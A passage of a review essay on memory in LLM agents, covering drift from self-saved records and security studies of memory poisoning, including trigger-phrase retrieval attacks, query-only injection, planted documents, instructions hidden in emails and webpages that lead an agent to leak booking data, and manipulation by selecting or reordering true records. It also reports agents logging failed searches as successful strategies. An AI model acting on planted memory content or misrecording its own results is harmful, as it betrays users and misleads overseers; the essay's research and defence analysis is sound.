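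They explain the benefit of deleting records by pointing to a problem they call *misaligned experience replay*, in which some records closely match new tasks but the agent's output differs greatly from theirs, so they offer little guidance. Most of the deleted records were of this kind.

However, a record's history is only a rough guide to its effect. EHRAgent retrieves four records at a time, and all four get the same credit or blame. A sound record that the agent retrieves mainly for hard tasks will look harmful. Deletion also creates a problem for auditors, because a deleted record may have influenced many decisions whose results are still in the store.

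### What newer models show

Xiong and colleagues repeated some of the driving tests with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and found the same trends. But they compared only the fixed store and strict selection, with and without deletion, so their evidence that adding everything makes an agent worse comes only from GPT-4o-mini.

Later work suggests that the problem also affects stronger models. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that kept lessons from both its successes and its failures, without merging or removing any. Its performance rose at first, then fell below that of an agent with no memory. With their own method, also called Hippo, the agent makes several attempts at each task, compares them to find a lesson, and checks the lesson against existing ones before saving it.

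On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 64.2% of the time with no memory, 64.0% and 64.4% with two established memory methods, and 72.9% with Hippo. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the same model improved from 81.5% to 88.5% with Hippo. A strong model can therefore still benefit from memory, but the benefit depends greatly on how the system selects and maintains its memories.

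Cao, Deng and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with Qwen3 models in *Remember Me, Refine Me*. Saving lessons from all new attempts often gave worse results than saving them only from successful ones. The researchers suggest that the cause of a failure is rarely clear from a single attempt. On AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps, Qwen3 32B solved 27.2% of tasks without memory, 31.5% with a fixed store of lessons, and 42.0% with a store that it updated as it worked. On BFCL-V3, another test of tool use, the updates added only 0.1 percentage points.

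New records can also crowd out useful old ones, although the average effect may be small. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026), ordinary memory updates reduced performance on old tasks by an average of 2.3%, compared with 0.7% when the system protected memories that had proved reliable.

### Errors that return in new summaries

Many of these systems store lessons or summaries alongside or instead of whole trajectories. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that this gives errors a second way to persist. In error propagation, the agent retrieves a faulty record and repeats the mistake. In what they call *error reproduction*, the agent acts wrongly because of a faulty rule, saves a record of those actions, and later derives a new rule from that record containing the same error. Deleting the original rule does not remove the new one.

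In the refund shop, an agent might wrongly conclude from one case that it should always pay for leaking appliances. It then pays several such claims and summarises its recent work as "customers with leaks receive refunds". If a reviewer deletes the original rule, the summary will remain, and several cases will seem to support it.

Wang and colleagues compared ways of storing experience on household tasks, web shopping and science experiments, with three models and ten rounds of learning. Averaged over the nine combinations of task type and model, agents that stored whole trajectories succeeded on 53.5% of new tasks, those that stored only lessons on 49.0%, and those that stored both on 49.3%. Their own method reached 59.9%. It saves trajectories, writes new guidance from them for each task when needed, and then discards the guidance. An ordinary ReAct agent averaged about 41%.

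They also compared discarding the guidance with saving it for later tasks:

| Model and task | Guidance saved | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household tasks | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, web shopping | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, web shopping | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Discarding guidance helped every time, and it helped the weaker model most. Error reproduction would explain this result, but so would a simpler cause, such as old guidance that does not suit the new task.

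Wang and colleagues came closer to testing reproduction itself by auditing the stored lessons. They flagged a lesson if the agent's success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks where it had retrieved that lesson than on other tasks. In most of the six settings, new lessons were more likely to be flagged if an earlier flagged lesson had been in the prompt when the agent produced the records behind them. The largest difference was 55 percentage points. They present this only as an association. Hard tasks could cause both the old and the new lesson to be flagged without any error passing between them.

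In a more controlled test, Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 AppWorld tasks with its weights and lessons fixed. It succeeded on 23.0% with no lessons, 40.0% with correct lessons and 20.0% with incorrect ones. This is good evidence that correct lessons help. The evidence that incorrect lessons hurt is weak, because the 3-point drop amounts to about one task.

Other studies describe how faulty lessons arise and persist. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026), annotators found cases where an agent credited the steps that had caused a failure. One agent used up all its allowed actions on an exhaustive search, then recorded the search as a successful strategy. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that lessons often help on similar tasks but harm performance on others, and that broad, vague lessons do more damage than specific ones. *KEEPER*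 (2026) describes how a false claim can survive alongside facts that are still valid as an agent repeatedly rewrites its memory.

### Advice that conflicts with the task

A lesson may be correct in general but wrong for the task at hand. *The Compliance Trap* (Chen, Bai and Yuille, 2026) studied how web agents respond when this happens. It used short passages of advice written for the test by hand or by a language model, not demonstrations or the agents' own records. Conflicting passages recommended a plausible route that did not achieve the goal. For example, one told the agent to review a product through the account page and avoid the product page, where the review form was.

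In the main comparison, the agent saw the passage at every step of a WebArena task. Five models followed the conflicting advice in their first action 63% to 72% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five, judged whether each run followed the advice. The last two columns compare success on the tasks where the agent followed the advice with success on the same tasks without the advice.

| Model | Followed the advice | Success without it | Success with it |
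|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 63% | 23.4% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63% | 38.1% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 69% | 26.4% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 46.3% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 66% | 49.0% | 23.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that bad advice lowers the success rates of stronger agents more, because they follow it about as often as weaker agents but start with higher rates. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that succeeds 23% of the time cannot lose 25 percentage points. Only the drops for Gemini and the larger Qwen model are too large to attribute to chance. The test's 77 tasks were also ones where memory had already changed the outcome for a Qwen model, so the effects are probably larger than on ordinary tasks.

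A second test avoids this selection problem. On 231 specially built tasks, conflicting advice lowered success by 9.5 to 26.0 points in four models, while irrelevant advice changed it by less than 3 points. Helpful advice raised success by 25 to 31 points.

Agents often corrected their course only after doing something irreversible, such as submitting the wrong form. In 45% to 61% of runs on these tasks, three open models strayed from their usual path and later returned to it, but they completed only 1.3% of tasks, compared with 11% to 23% without advice.

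Agents followed conflicting advice less often when they already had a plan. In the WebArena tests, four models adopted such advice on an average of 86% of tasks when they showed no strong preference of their own, and 43% when they did.

Moving the advice from the system prompt to the end of each page description changed the harm by at most 0.5 points but reduced the benefit of helpful advice by 4 to 16 points. Placement can matter more for other models and kinds of text. In an experiment described in the previous section, Grok largely ignored an instruction to continue harmful answers when they came from tool results.

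Chen and colleagues also compared formats, but with ordinary memories instead of deliberately conflicting ones. On 684 WebArena tasks, raw reflections, step-by-step workflows and lists of dos and don'ts all slightly lowered the success of Qwen3.5 9B and slightly raised that of Qwen3.5 27B. The lists had the largest effects, −1.9 points for the 9B model and +1.7 for the 27B. Using only memories that passed a quality check did not improve the results. These small average effects suggest that ordinary memories do much less harm than advice designed to mislead.

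Warning Qwen3.5 27B to verify the advice before acting on it reduced the harm from conflicting advice by 17.2 points, but also reduced the benefit of helpful advice by 11.0 points. The warning seems to have made the model less willing to follow any advice, without making it much better at telling good advice from bad.

### Records marked as successes or failures

The recorded outcome of an earlier case can matter as much as the case itself. In *The Envelope Layer*, Han (2026) varied whether an agent's memory recorded an earlier unsafe request as a success or a failure, then gave the agent a request of the same type. The agent complied in 81.2% of runs with a recorded success, 6.2% with a recorded failure, and 40.0% with no such record. With one record of each kind, it complied in 41% to 44% of runs, and the order of the two made no significant difference. In one of the four set-ups, however,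 agents with both records complied considerably more often than agents with none. The test used only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 80 runs for each memory condition.

This result complicates the advice to save only successful work, because that rule would keep the record that made the agent less safe and discard the one that protected it. The rule's effect also depends on what counts as a success. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, success meant a correct answer, but a company might count a case as successful because the customer gave it five stars.

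*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how an agent could drift without an attacker if it saves interactions that received good feedback and retrieves them when similar requests arrive. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) gives the example of a service agent that starts offering refunds to customers who have not asked for them. In the study's customer-service simulation, the agent's safety remained stable for many rounds and then collapsed at round 60. The researchers think that particular events in an agent's memory can trigger such a change. If so, a company that tested its agent for only the first 50 rounds could miss the problem.

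### From simulations to products

Simulations allow comparisons that would be almost impossible with real customers. A researcher can run the same tasks in the same order under two storage rules, or correct every saved output and change nothing else. Xiong and colleagues could therefore show that bad records lowered their driving agent's performance. A company whose agent is getting worse would also have to consider other possible causes, such as harder requests, changed tools and model updates.

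Simulations are much less informative about how fast a product would drift. The speed depends on how closely new requests resemble old ones, how often the agent makes mistakes, and how soon someone corrects them. In a benchmark, the designers' choice of tasks determines how similar the requests are, and most of these experiments involve no staff or customers who might complain about a bad decision. Drift could be slower in a shop where an accountant reviews refunds every week, or faster in one that receives hundreds of nearly identical claims a day.

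The way researchers create the records can also distort the results. Xu and colleagues found that hand-written histories can make agents look more reliable than they are. When one of these histories included a single step in which the agent checked its work, agents copied the check, which removed most of the harm from outdated experience. The agents' own histories seldom included such a step. Chen and colleagues' passages may instead make agents look less reliable than they are, because the passages were designed to mislead.

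Commercial memory services often summarise, merge and rewrite what they store, whereas Xiong and colleagues' agents kept each record unchanged. A company could estimate drift in its own product by replaying its logged requests under different storage rules, but it would still need people to judge which of the resulting decisions were right.

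## Security tests in which someone alters the store

Security researchers test what happens when someone plants a record in an agent's memory to change its later decisions, whereas replaying logged requests can show how the agent drifts without interference. The reported success rates range from 0% to nearly 100%, largely because studies give the attacker different access and count different steps as success. For an attack to work, the record must be stored, the agent must retrieve it, and the agent must act on it. An attack that usually succeeds at one step can still usually fail at the next.

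### Write access and a trigger phrase

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early test, gave the attacker a great deal of access. The attacker could add records directly to the store, study the retriever's encoder, and get a trigger phrase into the user's request. The retriever returned the planted records for requests with the phrase, while other requests worked almost as well as before.

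The researchers added only 20 planted records to a driving agent's store of about 23,000 experiences (0.09%), 4 to a question-answering agent's 10,000 passages (0.04%), and 2 to the 700 experiences of EHRAgent, the health-records agent from the previous section (0.29%). On average, all the records the agent retrieved were planted in 81.2% of test requests. When that happened, the agent produced the attacker's chosen action 59.4% of the time. The harmful end result, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6% of requests.

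The paper's abstract gives an average success rate above 80%, which matches only the retrieval figure. The end-to-end figure is also hard to interpret. It is higher than the product of the retrieval and action rates, about 48%, so some of the harmful results must have come about in another way. In tests of one version of EHRAgent running on Llama 3, AgentPoison filled the prompt with planted records in every request and an older attack did so in only 31.1%, yet the harmful result occurred in 65.6% of requests under both. Without any attack, that agent answered only 37.7% of questions correctly, so the harm measure probably includes ordinary mistakes.

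In the same experiment, the choice of model strongly affected how often the agent acted on the planted records. EHRAgent retrieved them almost every time with both GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, but it then took the attacker's action in 97.9% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 21.5% with Llama 3.

### Planting records without access to the store

Few attackers can write directly to a company's example store. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, therefore tested an attacker who is an ordinary user of an agent with a shared memory. In this attack, called MINJA, the user sends requests that lead the agent itself to write misleading records. For instance, the records may list one patient's data under another patient's number, so a clinician who later asks about the first patient gets the second patient's data.

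Across four datasets, three agents produced and saved the attacker's intended record for 98.2% of attack requests, and 76.8% of later test requests had the result the attacker wanted. The second figure ranged from 57.0% for EHRAgent with one hospital database to 98.9% for a shopping agent running on GPT-4o. However, the attacker sent many of the requests. In the EHRAgent tests, 15 attack requests were mixed with 50 ordinary ones, and the memory started with only four records, so at least a fifth of the final memory was probably malicious. That is a far larger share than in AgentPoison.

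An outsider may not need an account to plant content in an agent's memory. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested attackers who could only send the user an email or calendar invitation. The tests ran 16 scenarios on five memory agents with four models, after each agent had built up a memory of a simulated working week. The agents saved the planted content about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time.

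ExpeL, the only one of the five agents that stores trajectories, had the lowest rates, between 28% and 63% depending on the model. Torres and colleagues think this is because it treats memories as earlier examples rather than authoritative facts. If so, planting demonstrations might be a less effective attack than planting facts. But the planted emails contained claims and instructions, not worked examples, so the test does not show how ExpeL would respond to a false demonstration. When a standard malicious command was placed directly in its input, ExpeL obeyed 92% of the time, by far the highest rate of the five.

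The attacker also has to predict what users will ask. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), an external memory manager retrieved planted memories for 90% to 95% of requests close to the attacker's goal, but for only 3% to 8% of distant ones.

### Nine per cent of the store, half of what the agent retrieves

The planted records that most resemble demonstrations are those in *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025). Each pairs a request with a description of how to handle it and is labeled as safe and validated. The malicious ones recommend dangerous shortcuts, such as skipping data checks. An attacker puts them in a file that looks like ordinary project documentation, and the agent saves them when it processes the file.

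The test store held 100 sound records and 10 malicious ones. Srivastava and He then ran 12 ordinary requests, for which the agent retrieved 48 records in total, 23 of them malicious:

share of the store = 10 / (100 + 10) = 9.1%

share of retrieved records = 23 / 48 = 47.9%

If retrieval had been random, only about 4 of the 48 would have been malicious, so malicious records appeared about 5.3 times as often as expected by chance. The average prompt contained four records, nearly two of them malicious.

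The malicious records were retrieved so often partly because the retriever combines the three best matches by keyword with the three best by vector similarity, so a record needs to rank highly in only one of the two lists. The researchers also wrote all 12 requests themselves, on subjects the malicious records covered, such as data cleaning and schema checks. The 9.1% share was also a choice, because the attacker's document supplied the 100 sound records as well as the 10 malicious ones. The result shows that a small share of a store can fill half of a prompt, but the ratio of 5.3 would not apply to other stores.

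The paper's abstract says that the agent adopts the unsafe patterns, but the paper measures only retrieval. It doesn't report how often the agent skipped a check or took any other shortcut. The 47.9% figure measures exposure, and the AgentPoison results for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 show how differently two models can act on the same exposure.

The four attacks compare as follows:

| Attack | Attacker's access | Share of store altered | Written | Retrieved | Acted on |
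|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, by Chen and colleagues | Adds records directly, and a trigger phrase appears in the request | 0.04% to 0.29% | Assumed | 81.2% of requests (planted records only) | 59.4% of those |
| MINJA, by Dong and colleagues | Sends requests as an ordinary user | Probably a fifth or more for EHRAgent | 98.2% | Not given separately | 76.8% |
| MemoryGraft, by Srivastava and He | Supplies a document that the agent processes | 9.1% | Assumed once the agent runs the document's code | 47.9% of retrieved records | Not measured |
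| Email attack, by Torres and colleagues | Sends an email or invitation | One message after a working week | About 98% | About 94% with two of the models | About 60% |

### When the store already holds legitimate records

Many tests begin with an empty or nearly empty memory, which favours the attacker. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the MINJA attack on a health-records agent with and without legitimate records already in its memory. There were only six of these records, two of them about the targeted patient. The agent retrieved up to three records for each request.

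| Model | Success, empty memory | Success, six legitimate records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 6.67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.94% | 0% |

Llama still accepted nearly all the malicious records into memory, but it no longer acted on them. Sunil and colleagues suggest that the legitimate records gave it a correct pattern to follow.

Retrieving more records brought much of the risk back. With four attack requests and the same six legitimate records, the attack success rate against GPT-4o-mini was 6% with three retrieved records, 20% with five and 38% with ten. For Llama, it was 0%, 13% and 27%. If the memory was reset between trials, it held only about ten records, so a limit of ten would have returned all of them. GPT-4o-mini's prompt would then have included every malicious record, yet the attack still succeeded less often than it did with an empty initial memory. This suggests that legitimate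 records help both by taking up places in the prompt and by reducing the influence of malicious records that appear alongside them.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) also found, more generally, that agents which save and retrieve more do better on long tasks but are more exposed to poisoning.

Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be much harder in real hospital systems, which hold millions of records. Their evidence is thin. All their attack trials involved one pair of patients and one question, with 50 variations in the attacker's wording. Their retriever also compared texts by the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. This method strongly favours records with the same patient number and similar wording.

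Dong and colleagues found that the effect of extra records varies greatly. They raised the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100 while keeping the number of attack requests the same:

| Agent and data | 25 ordinary requests | 100 ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III hospital data | 68.9% | 31.1% |
| EHRAgent, eICU hospital data | 95.6% | 88.9% |
| Shopping agent, Webshop | 98.9% | 97.8% |

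They think that questions about MIMIC-III are so short and alike that the agent easily retrieves ordinary records instead of malicious ones. So sound records close to the targeted request are probably what protects an agent. A large store without relevant records offers little protection, as AgentPoison demonstrated with 20 planted records among 23,000. In the refund shop, three sound cases about kettles might keep a false precedent about kettles out of the prompt, but ten thousand cases about coats would do little to help.

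### One altered observation and many later tasks

Most of these tests check a single later request, whereas a memory can affect an agent for months. *MemoryDojo* measures how often one planted text changes what an agent does over a series of tasks. It contains 155 series, which the paper calls trajectories, of 3 to 60 tasks each. In 93 of them, all tasks come from a single area (office work, travel, banking or workplace chat). Another 31 mix the four areas, and the last 31 repeat the mixed series after a history of ordinary conversations.

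The attacker's only action is to add text to the result of one tool call, usually in the first task. The agent then continues with ordinary tasks, retrieving from memory before each one and writing to it afterwards. The attacker's goals include getting the agent to make a small bank transfer, send an unwanted email or recommend a particular hotel. The hotel recommendation resembles the commercial manipulation of memory covered in the next section.

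Two of the measures concern what the agent does later:

task rate = later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted / all later tasks

run rate = runs with at least one such task / all runs

The benchmark does not count the task in which the agent first encountered the text, so the text can affect the results only through memory. It also records whether the text was saved to memory and whether the agent retrieved it. A language model makes these judgements and accepts rewritten or partial versions of the text.

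The researchers tested five memory systems. A-MEM keeps linked notes, Graphiti a network of facts, Mem0 a list of extracted facts, and Memora facts linked to the original sessions. Letta keeps several tiers of memory, one of which is always in the prompt. In one condition the planted text was untuned, and in another a second model had revised it after practice runs in a separate environment. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent and all tasks in one area, the results were:

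| Memory system | Retrieved, untuned | Task rate, untuned | Retrieved, tuned | Task rate, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8% | 21.0% | 93.4% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 33.4% | 7.8% | 30.6% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 64.9% | 15.3% | 72.2% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% | 7.9% | 71.7% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 86.2% | 20.4% | 92.8% | 29.8% |

Untuned text affected 8% to 21% of later tasks, and tuned text affected 9% to 46%. Four of the systems saved the untuned text in some form at least 97% of the time, and Mem0 did so 61% of the time. The large differences among those four systems arose after they saved the text. In one banking run, for example, Graphiti stored the planted text word for word, but the facts it later returned to the agent did not include it.

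#### Why retrieval often did not lead to action

When the agent retrieved untuned text, it did what the attacker wanted only about a quarter of the time with four of the systems, and 14% of the time with Mem0. The task at hand partly explains why the agent often retrieved the text without acting on it. In the mixed series, A-MEM retrieved the text in 82% of tasks in the attacker's chosen area and in 66% of other tasks. Once the agent had the text, it acted on it 27% of the time in the chosen area and only 5% of the time elsewhere. For example, the agent may retrieve an instruction about bank transfers while comparing rental cars, a task the instruction has little to do with.

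The effect also depends on the model. In Letta, GLM-5.3-Flash retrieved the tuned text for every later task but acted on it in only 15%, while GPT-5.6-Luna retrieved the same text for 72% and acted on it in 46%. The retrieval figures include partial or rewritten versions, which may no longer tell the agent clearly what to do.

Tuning mainly affected whether the agent acted on the text it retrieved. For Letta, it raised retrieval by only 7 points, but the share of retrievals that led to action rose from 24% to 64%. A test that measures only how easily a text can enter the prompt would therefore miss most of the difference between the tuned and untuned versions.

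#### Why a rate of 5% can still be serious

The task rates were much lower after about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation, at 0% to 5%. But these runs also mixed the four areas, so comparing them with the 9% to 46% above would exaggerate the effect of the conversations. The mixed series without earlier conversations are a fairer comparison:

| Memory system | Task rate, mixed areas | Run rate, mixed areas | Task rate, after conversations | Run rate, after conversations |
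|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 8.2% | 46.8% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 2.7% | 25.0% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 14.3% | 37.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 6.4% | 32.3% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 8.4% | 60.5% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

For Memora, each of the 31 series ran once for each of four attacker goals, for a total of 124 runs and 2,596 later tasks. The agent did what the attacker wanted in about 138 of these tasks (a task rate of 5.3%). Those tasks occurred in 56 of the runs (a run rate of 45.2%), or about 2.5 tasks per affected run.

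A company that wants to know what share of its agent's tasks will go wrong needs the task rate. If a single bad transfer would be a serious loss, the run rate is more useful, because it gives the chance that one altered observation leads to at least one harmful action. A longer series of tasks would probably give a higher run rate. A spot check of ten later tasks from an affected Memora run could easily find nothing wrong.

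The earlier conversations had their effect mostly by competing with the planted text for retrieval. With Memora, the share of tasks in which the agent retrieved the planted text fell from 74% to 44%, but it still acted on about 12% of those retrievals. Letta changed the most, with its retrieval rate falling from 56% to 8% and the agent never acting on the text. The researchers think the earlier conversations affected what Letta moved into the part of memory that is always in the prompt. Letta's low rate doesn't prove that it is safe, because when the planted text arrived first, its agent acted on the text in a larger share of tasks than any other system's.

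#### Instructions that turn into precedents

MemoryDojo's results show that stored text can change an agent's behaviour long after the agent first read it. They do not measure experience-following, because the test plants instructions rather than demonstrations. A false record of a past refund could have a larger or smaller effect than a false instruction to pay refunds.

The difference becomes less clear as a run continues. An agent that obeys the text may save a record of doing so, and that record is an example of the unwanted behaviour. With tuned text in A-MEM, 63% of the tasks in which the agent retrieved planted content included at least one entry the system had written or rewritten after the original attack. The researchers suggest that several such entries can make an instruction look like an established precedent.

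### True records, kept selectively or merged in a different order

All the attacks described so far add false or malicious text. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone can change an agent's behaviour using only true records. The agent in the study reads a set of past experiences, writes a general policy from them and uses this policy in later decisions. The researchers changed this process in five ways. Two added false content, either by writing it directly into memory or by putting fabricated records among the true ones. The other three used only true records and changed the context in which they seemed to apply, which of them the agent kept, or the order in which it merged them.

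Suppose the agent in the refund shop has room for only ten of twenty genuine cases about late claims. Someone who keeps the ten that ended in a refund could lead the agent to write a policy of paying late claims, even though no record is false. Less obviously, if the agent updates its policy after every few cases, its final policy can depend on which cases came last.

The benchmark has 1,016 cases, which the researchers turned into multiple-choice and open questions for six models. These are the multiple-choice results for the two changes that leave every record intact:

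| Model | Different true records kept | Same records, different order |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 71.3% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 68.3% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.4% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 84.3% | 95.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.9% | 56.8% |

These rates include only questions that the model answered as intended both without memory and with a normally formed memory. This excludes questions that the model would have got wrong anyway, but it also means the rates are not shares of all decisions. Each model has its own set of eligible questions, so the table does not rank the models by safety. The researchers also built every scenario around a choice that the altered memory could change, and agents using real stores may seldom face such choices.

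Control tests support the explanation. DeepSeek gave the intended answer 96.2% of the time when it formed its memory from all the available records, and 28.8% of the time when it had only the chosen subset. Having more records could account for some of this difference, but the main comparison keeps the number of records the same.

To test the effect of order, the researchers compared the harmful sequence with random ones on the same questions. DeepSeek gave the intended answer 42.1% of the time after the harmful sequence and 77.5% after random ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 62.4% and 83.5% of the time. So even a random order changed 17% to 22% of answers that had been right with a normally formed memory. An agent that merges its records in whatever order they arrive could therefore start getting answers wrong without an attacker.

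The effects are far larger than the 2 points that Li and colleagues found for the order of examples in a prompt, but the two experiments measured different things. Pan and colleagues chose a harmful order, counted only cases that could change, and tested how the order affected a written policy that stayed in memory. The size of the effect also depends on the rule for updating the policy and on which records come last. Besides checking whether each record is true, an auditor would therefore need a log of which records the agent discarded and when it merged the rest.

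### What screening catches and what it costs

A system can screen records before saving them, after retrieving them, or just before the agent acts. *MemPoison* (2026), another benchmark, found that no single type of defence covered all these stages. Results also depend heavily on the attack, as Pan and colleagues found when they tested five defences with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded:

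| Defence | Different true records kept | Different order | Average of all five changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| Keyword filter | 68.9% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| Memory sanitisation | 68.9% | 55.2% | 58.5% |
| Language model as judge | 68.2% | 53.6% | 57.5% |
| Task Shield | 63.6% | 53.0% | 54.3% |
| A-MemGuard | 69.9% | 21.4% | 50.6% |

A-MemGuard, which checks whether memories agree, greatly reduced the effect of order but did not reduce the effect of selective keeping. It also made the model give unintended answers to 2.4% of the eligible questions when the memory was clean. The weak results for filters and judges are unsurprising, since true records contain nothing suspicious.

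Judges can also fail when the content is false. Sunil and colleagues gave each candidate record a trust score, based partly on an assessment by the model that ran the agent. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates and left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, including 54 malicious records, and gave them all perfect scores. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag risky requests in general. It caught 123 of 135 attacks on EHRAgent with the MIMIC-III data but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests. On the shopping agent, it caught only 53 of 135 attacks.

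AM-Sentry, the defence that Torres and colleagues propose, does better by screening twice. Its strictest policy uses two language-model judges to decide what the agent may save, and a second screen checks what it retrieves. Together, the two screens reduced successful attacks from about 60% to below 12% on average with three of the models, and to 20% with Llama 3.1 8B. With Llama, the first screen alone let through 77% of malicious content, so the defence needs a capable judge. In tests with the A-MEM agent, the match between the agent's answers and the reference answers fell by only 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But each new memory can require two extra model calls, and retrieval requires further calls. The researchers did not test attackers who knew about the defence and adapted to it.

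*MemShield*, by Deshmukh and Das, describes a defence that first checks metadata, such as who wrote the retrieved records and whether they arrived in a burst, and sends only unclear batches to a language-model judge. In tests with four models, three retrievers, four datasets and 12 attacks, the median share of attacks detected rose from 0.30 to 1.00, with 67.8% fewer judge calls. The method also limits the expected false-alarm rate to about 8.2%. It suits coordinated attacks that leave several related records. A single planted email, or one altered tool result as in MemoryDojo, would probably give it much less to detect.

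Checking where a record came from can take even less computation. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) compared five types of defence on eight models. Scoring the trustworthiness of the content failed against 68% of attacks that reached memory indirectly, for example through a summary. A fixed rule that ties a memory's authority to its origin stopped all direct and indirect attacks without blocking legitimate actions. The rule takes 1.3 microseconds per decision, compared with about two seconds for a call to a judge. The rule would probably not help against selective keeping, because those records are true and come from the proper source.

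The time a check takes also depends on when it runs. *MEMSAD* (2026) describes a screen that takes about 2 milliseconds for each new record and adds no time at retrieval. A check on retrieved records must run for every request, and it takes longer when more records are retrieved.

Almost all of an agent's traffic is harmless, so false alarms can matter more than the price of a defence's model calls. *The Price of Safety* measured four defences on ordinary conversations with no attack. Defences that ran before a memory was written added 0% to 1.5% to token use, one that used a model to judge each retrieved memory added 3.0%, and all four together added 4.5%. None caused a detectable loss of accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of a few points.

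The check at retrieval wrongly removed some memories, a problem that the accuracy scores did not show. It removed only 2.2% of the memories it judged, but because the agent retrieved ten memories for each question, 14.9% of questions lost at least one. An audit of 50 removals found that the content of the memory justified only two. Losing a memory rarely changed an answer in this test, perhaps because other memories contained the same facts. It could have a larger effect on an agent that relies on two precedents to decide a refund.

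False alarms also make audits harder. If a screen removes a record from the prompt, a log of what the retriever returned no longer matches what the model received, and an auditor would also need a log of what the screen removed. Screening does not undo decisions an agent has already made with a planted record, and cleaning up afterwards requires a way to find that record, as MemAudit did for records planted by MINJA.

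## Reports from deployed systems

In the security tests, researchers staged the attacks, so the results show what an attacker could achieve but not how often anyone alters an AI system's memory in everyday use. The most detailed field evidence comes from Microsoft, whose security researchers found businesses trying to advertise themselves through AI assistants' memories.

### Advertising planted in assistants' memories

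On 10 February, Microsoft (2026) reported such attempts by 31 companies in 14 industries. They typically involved a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website that opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in. The request was for a summary, but it also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations.

The researchers found 50 distinct prompts by reviewing AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They traced the practice to free, ready-made tools whose makers advertise them as a way to build a presence in "AI memory". All the companies involved were legitimate businesses. Some prompts promoted health or finance websites, where a biased recommendation could do serious harm, and one promoted a security vendor.

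These figures are counts of attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked the buttons, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether any recommendations changed. In a demonstration with an invented website, an assistant added the site to its stored memories, so these prompts can change what an assistant stores. But Microsoft says that how well the prompts worked varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier could no longer be reproduced in its own assistant, Copilot. The post's most striking case, in which a finance chief commits millions to a cloud provider because of a planted recommendation, is hypothetical.

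Laboratory results cannot fill this gap, because the email tests by Torres and colleagues used different agents, with different protections and different planted text. The count also does not show how common the practice is, because Microsoft does not give the total number of links it reviewed. The true number of prompts is probably above 50, since the search would have missed any button whose link nobody emailed.

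Second-hand accounts can also inflate the figures. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, attributes the attempts to over 50 companies. That figure appears to be the number of prompts, not the number of companies.

### Researchers' tests on commercial services

In October 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated a complete attack on a commercial service, from writing to an agent's memory through to the harmful action. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* describes a travel assistant that the researchers built with Amazon Bedrock Agents. Bedrock Agents uses a language model to summarise the conversation at the end of each session, then adds the summary to the agent's system instructions in later sessions.

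The researchers, posing as a customer, asked the assistant to read a webpage with hidden instructions. The instructions ended up in the session summary. When the customer returned several days later to book a trip, the assistant booked it correctly but also sent the booking details to a server that stood in for the attacker's. The customer saw nothing unusual in either session.

This was a demonstration with no real victim, and Unit 42 gives no success rate. The researchers had left Amazon's optional filter against such attacks off. Amazon replied that customers can easily prevent the problem by turning the filter on. Unit 42 agrees that the built-in protections can stop this particular attack and says it found no vulnerability in the platform. The risk to real customers therefore depends partly on how many run agents without the filter, which a test like this cannot measure.

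Each customer in the test had a separate memory, so the planted text could affect only one person. Text planted in an example store that serves all customers could affect more than one.

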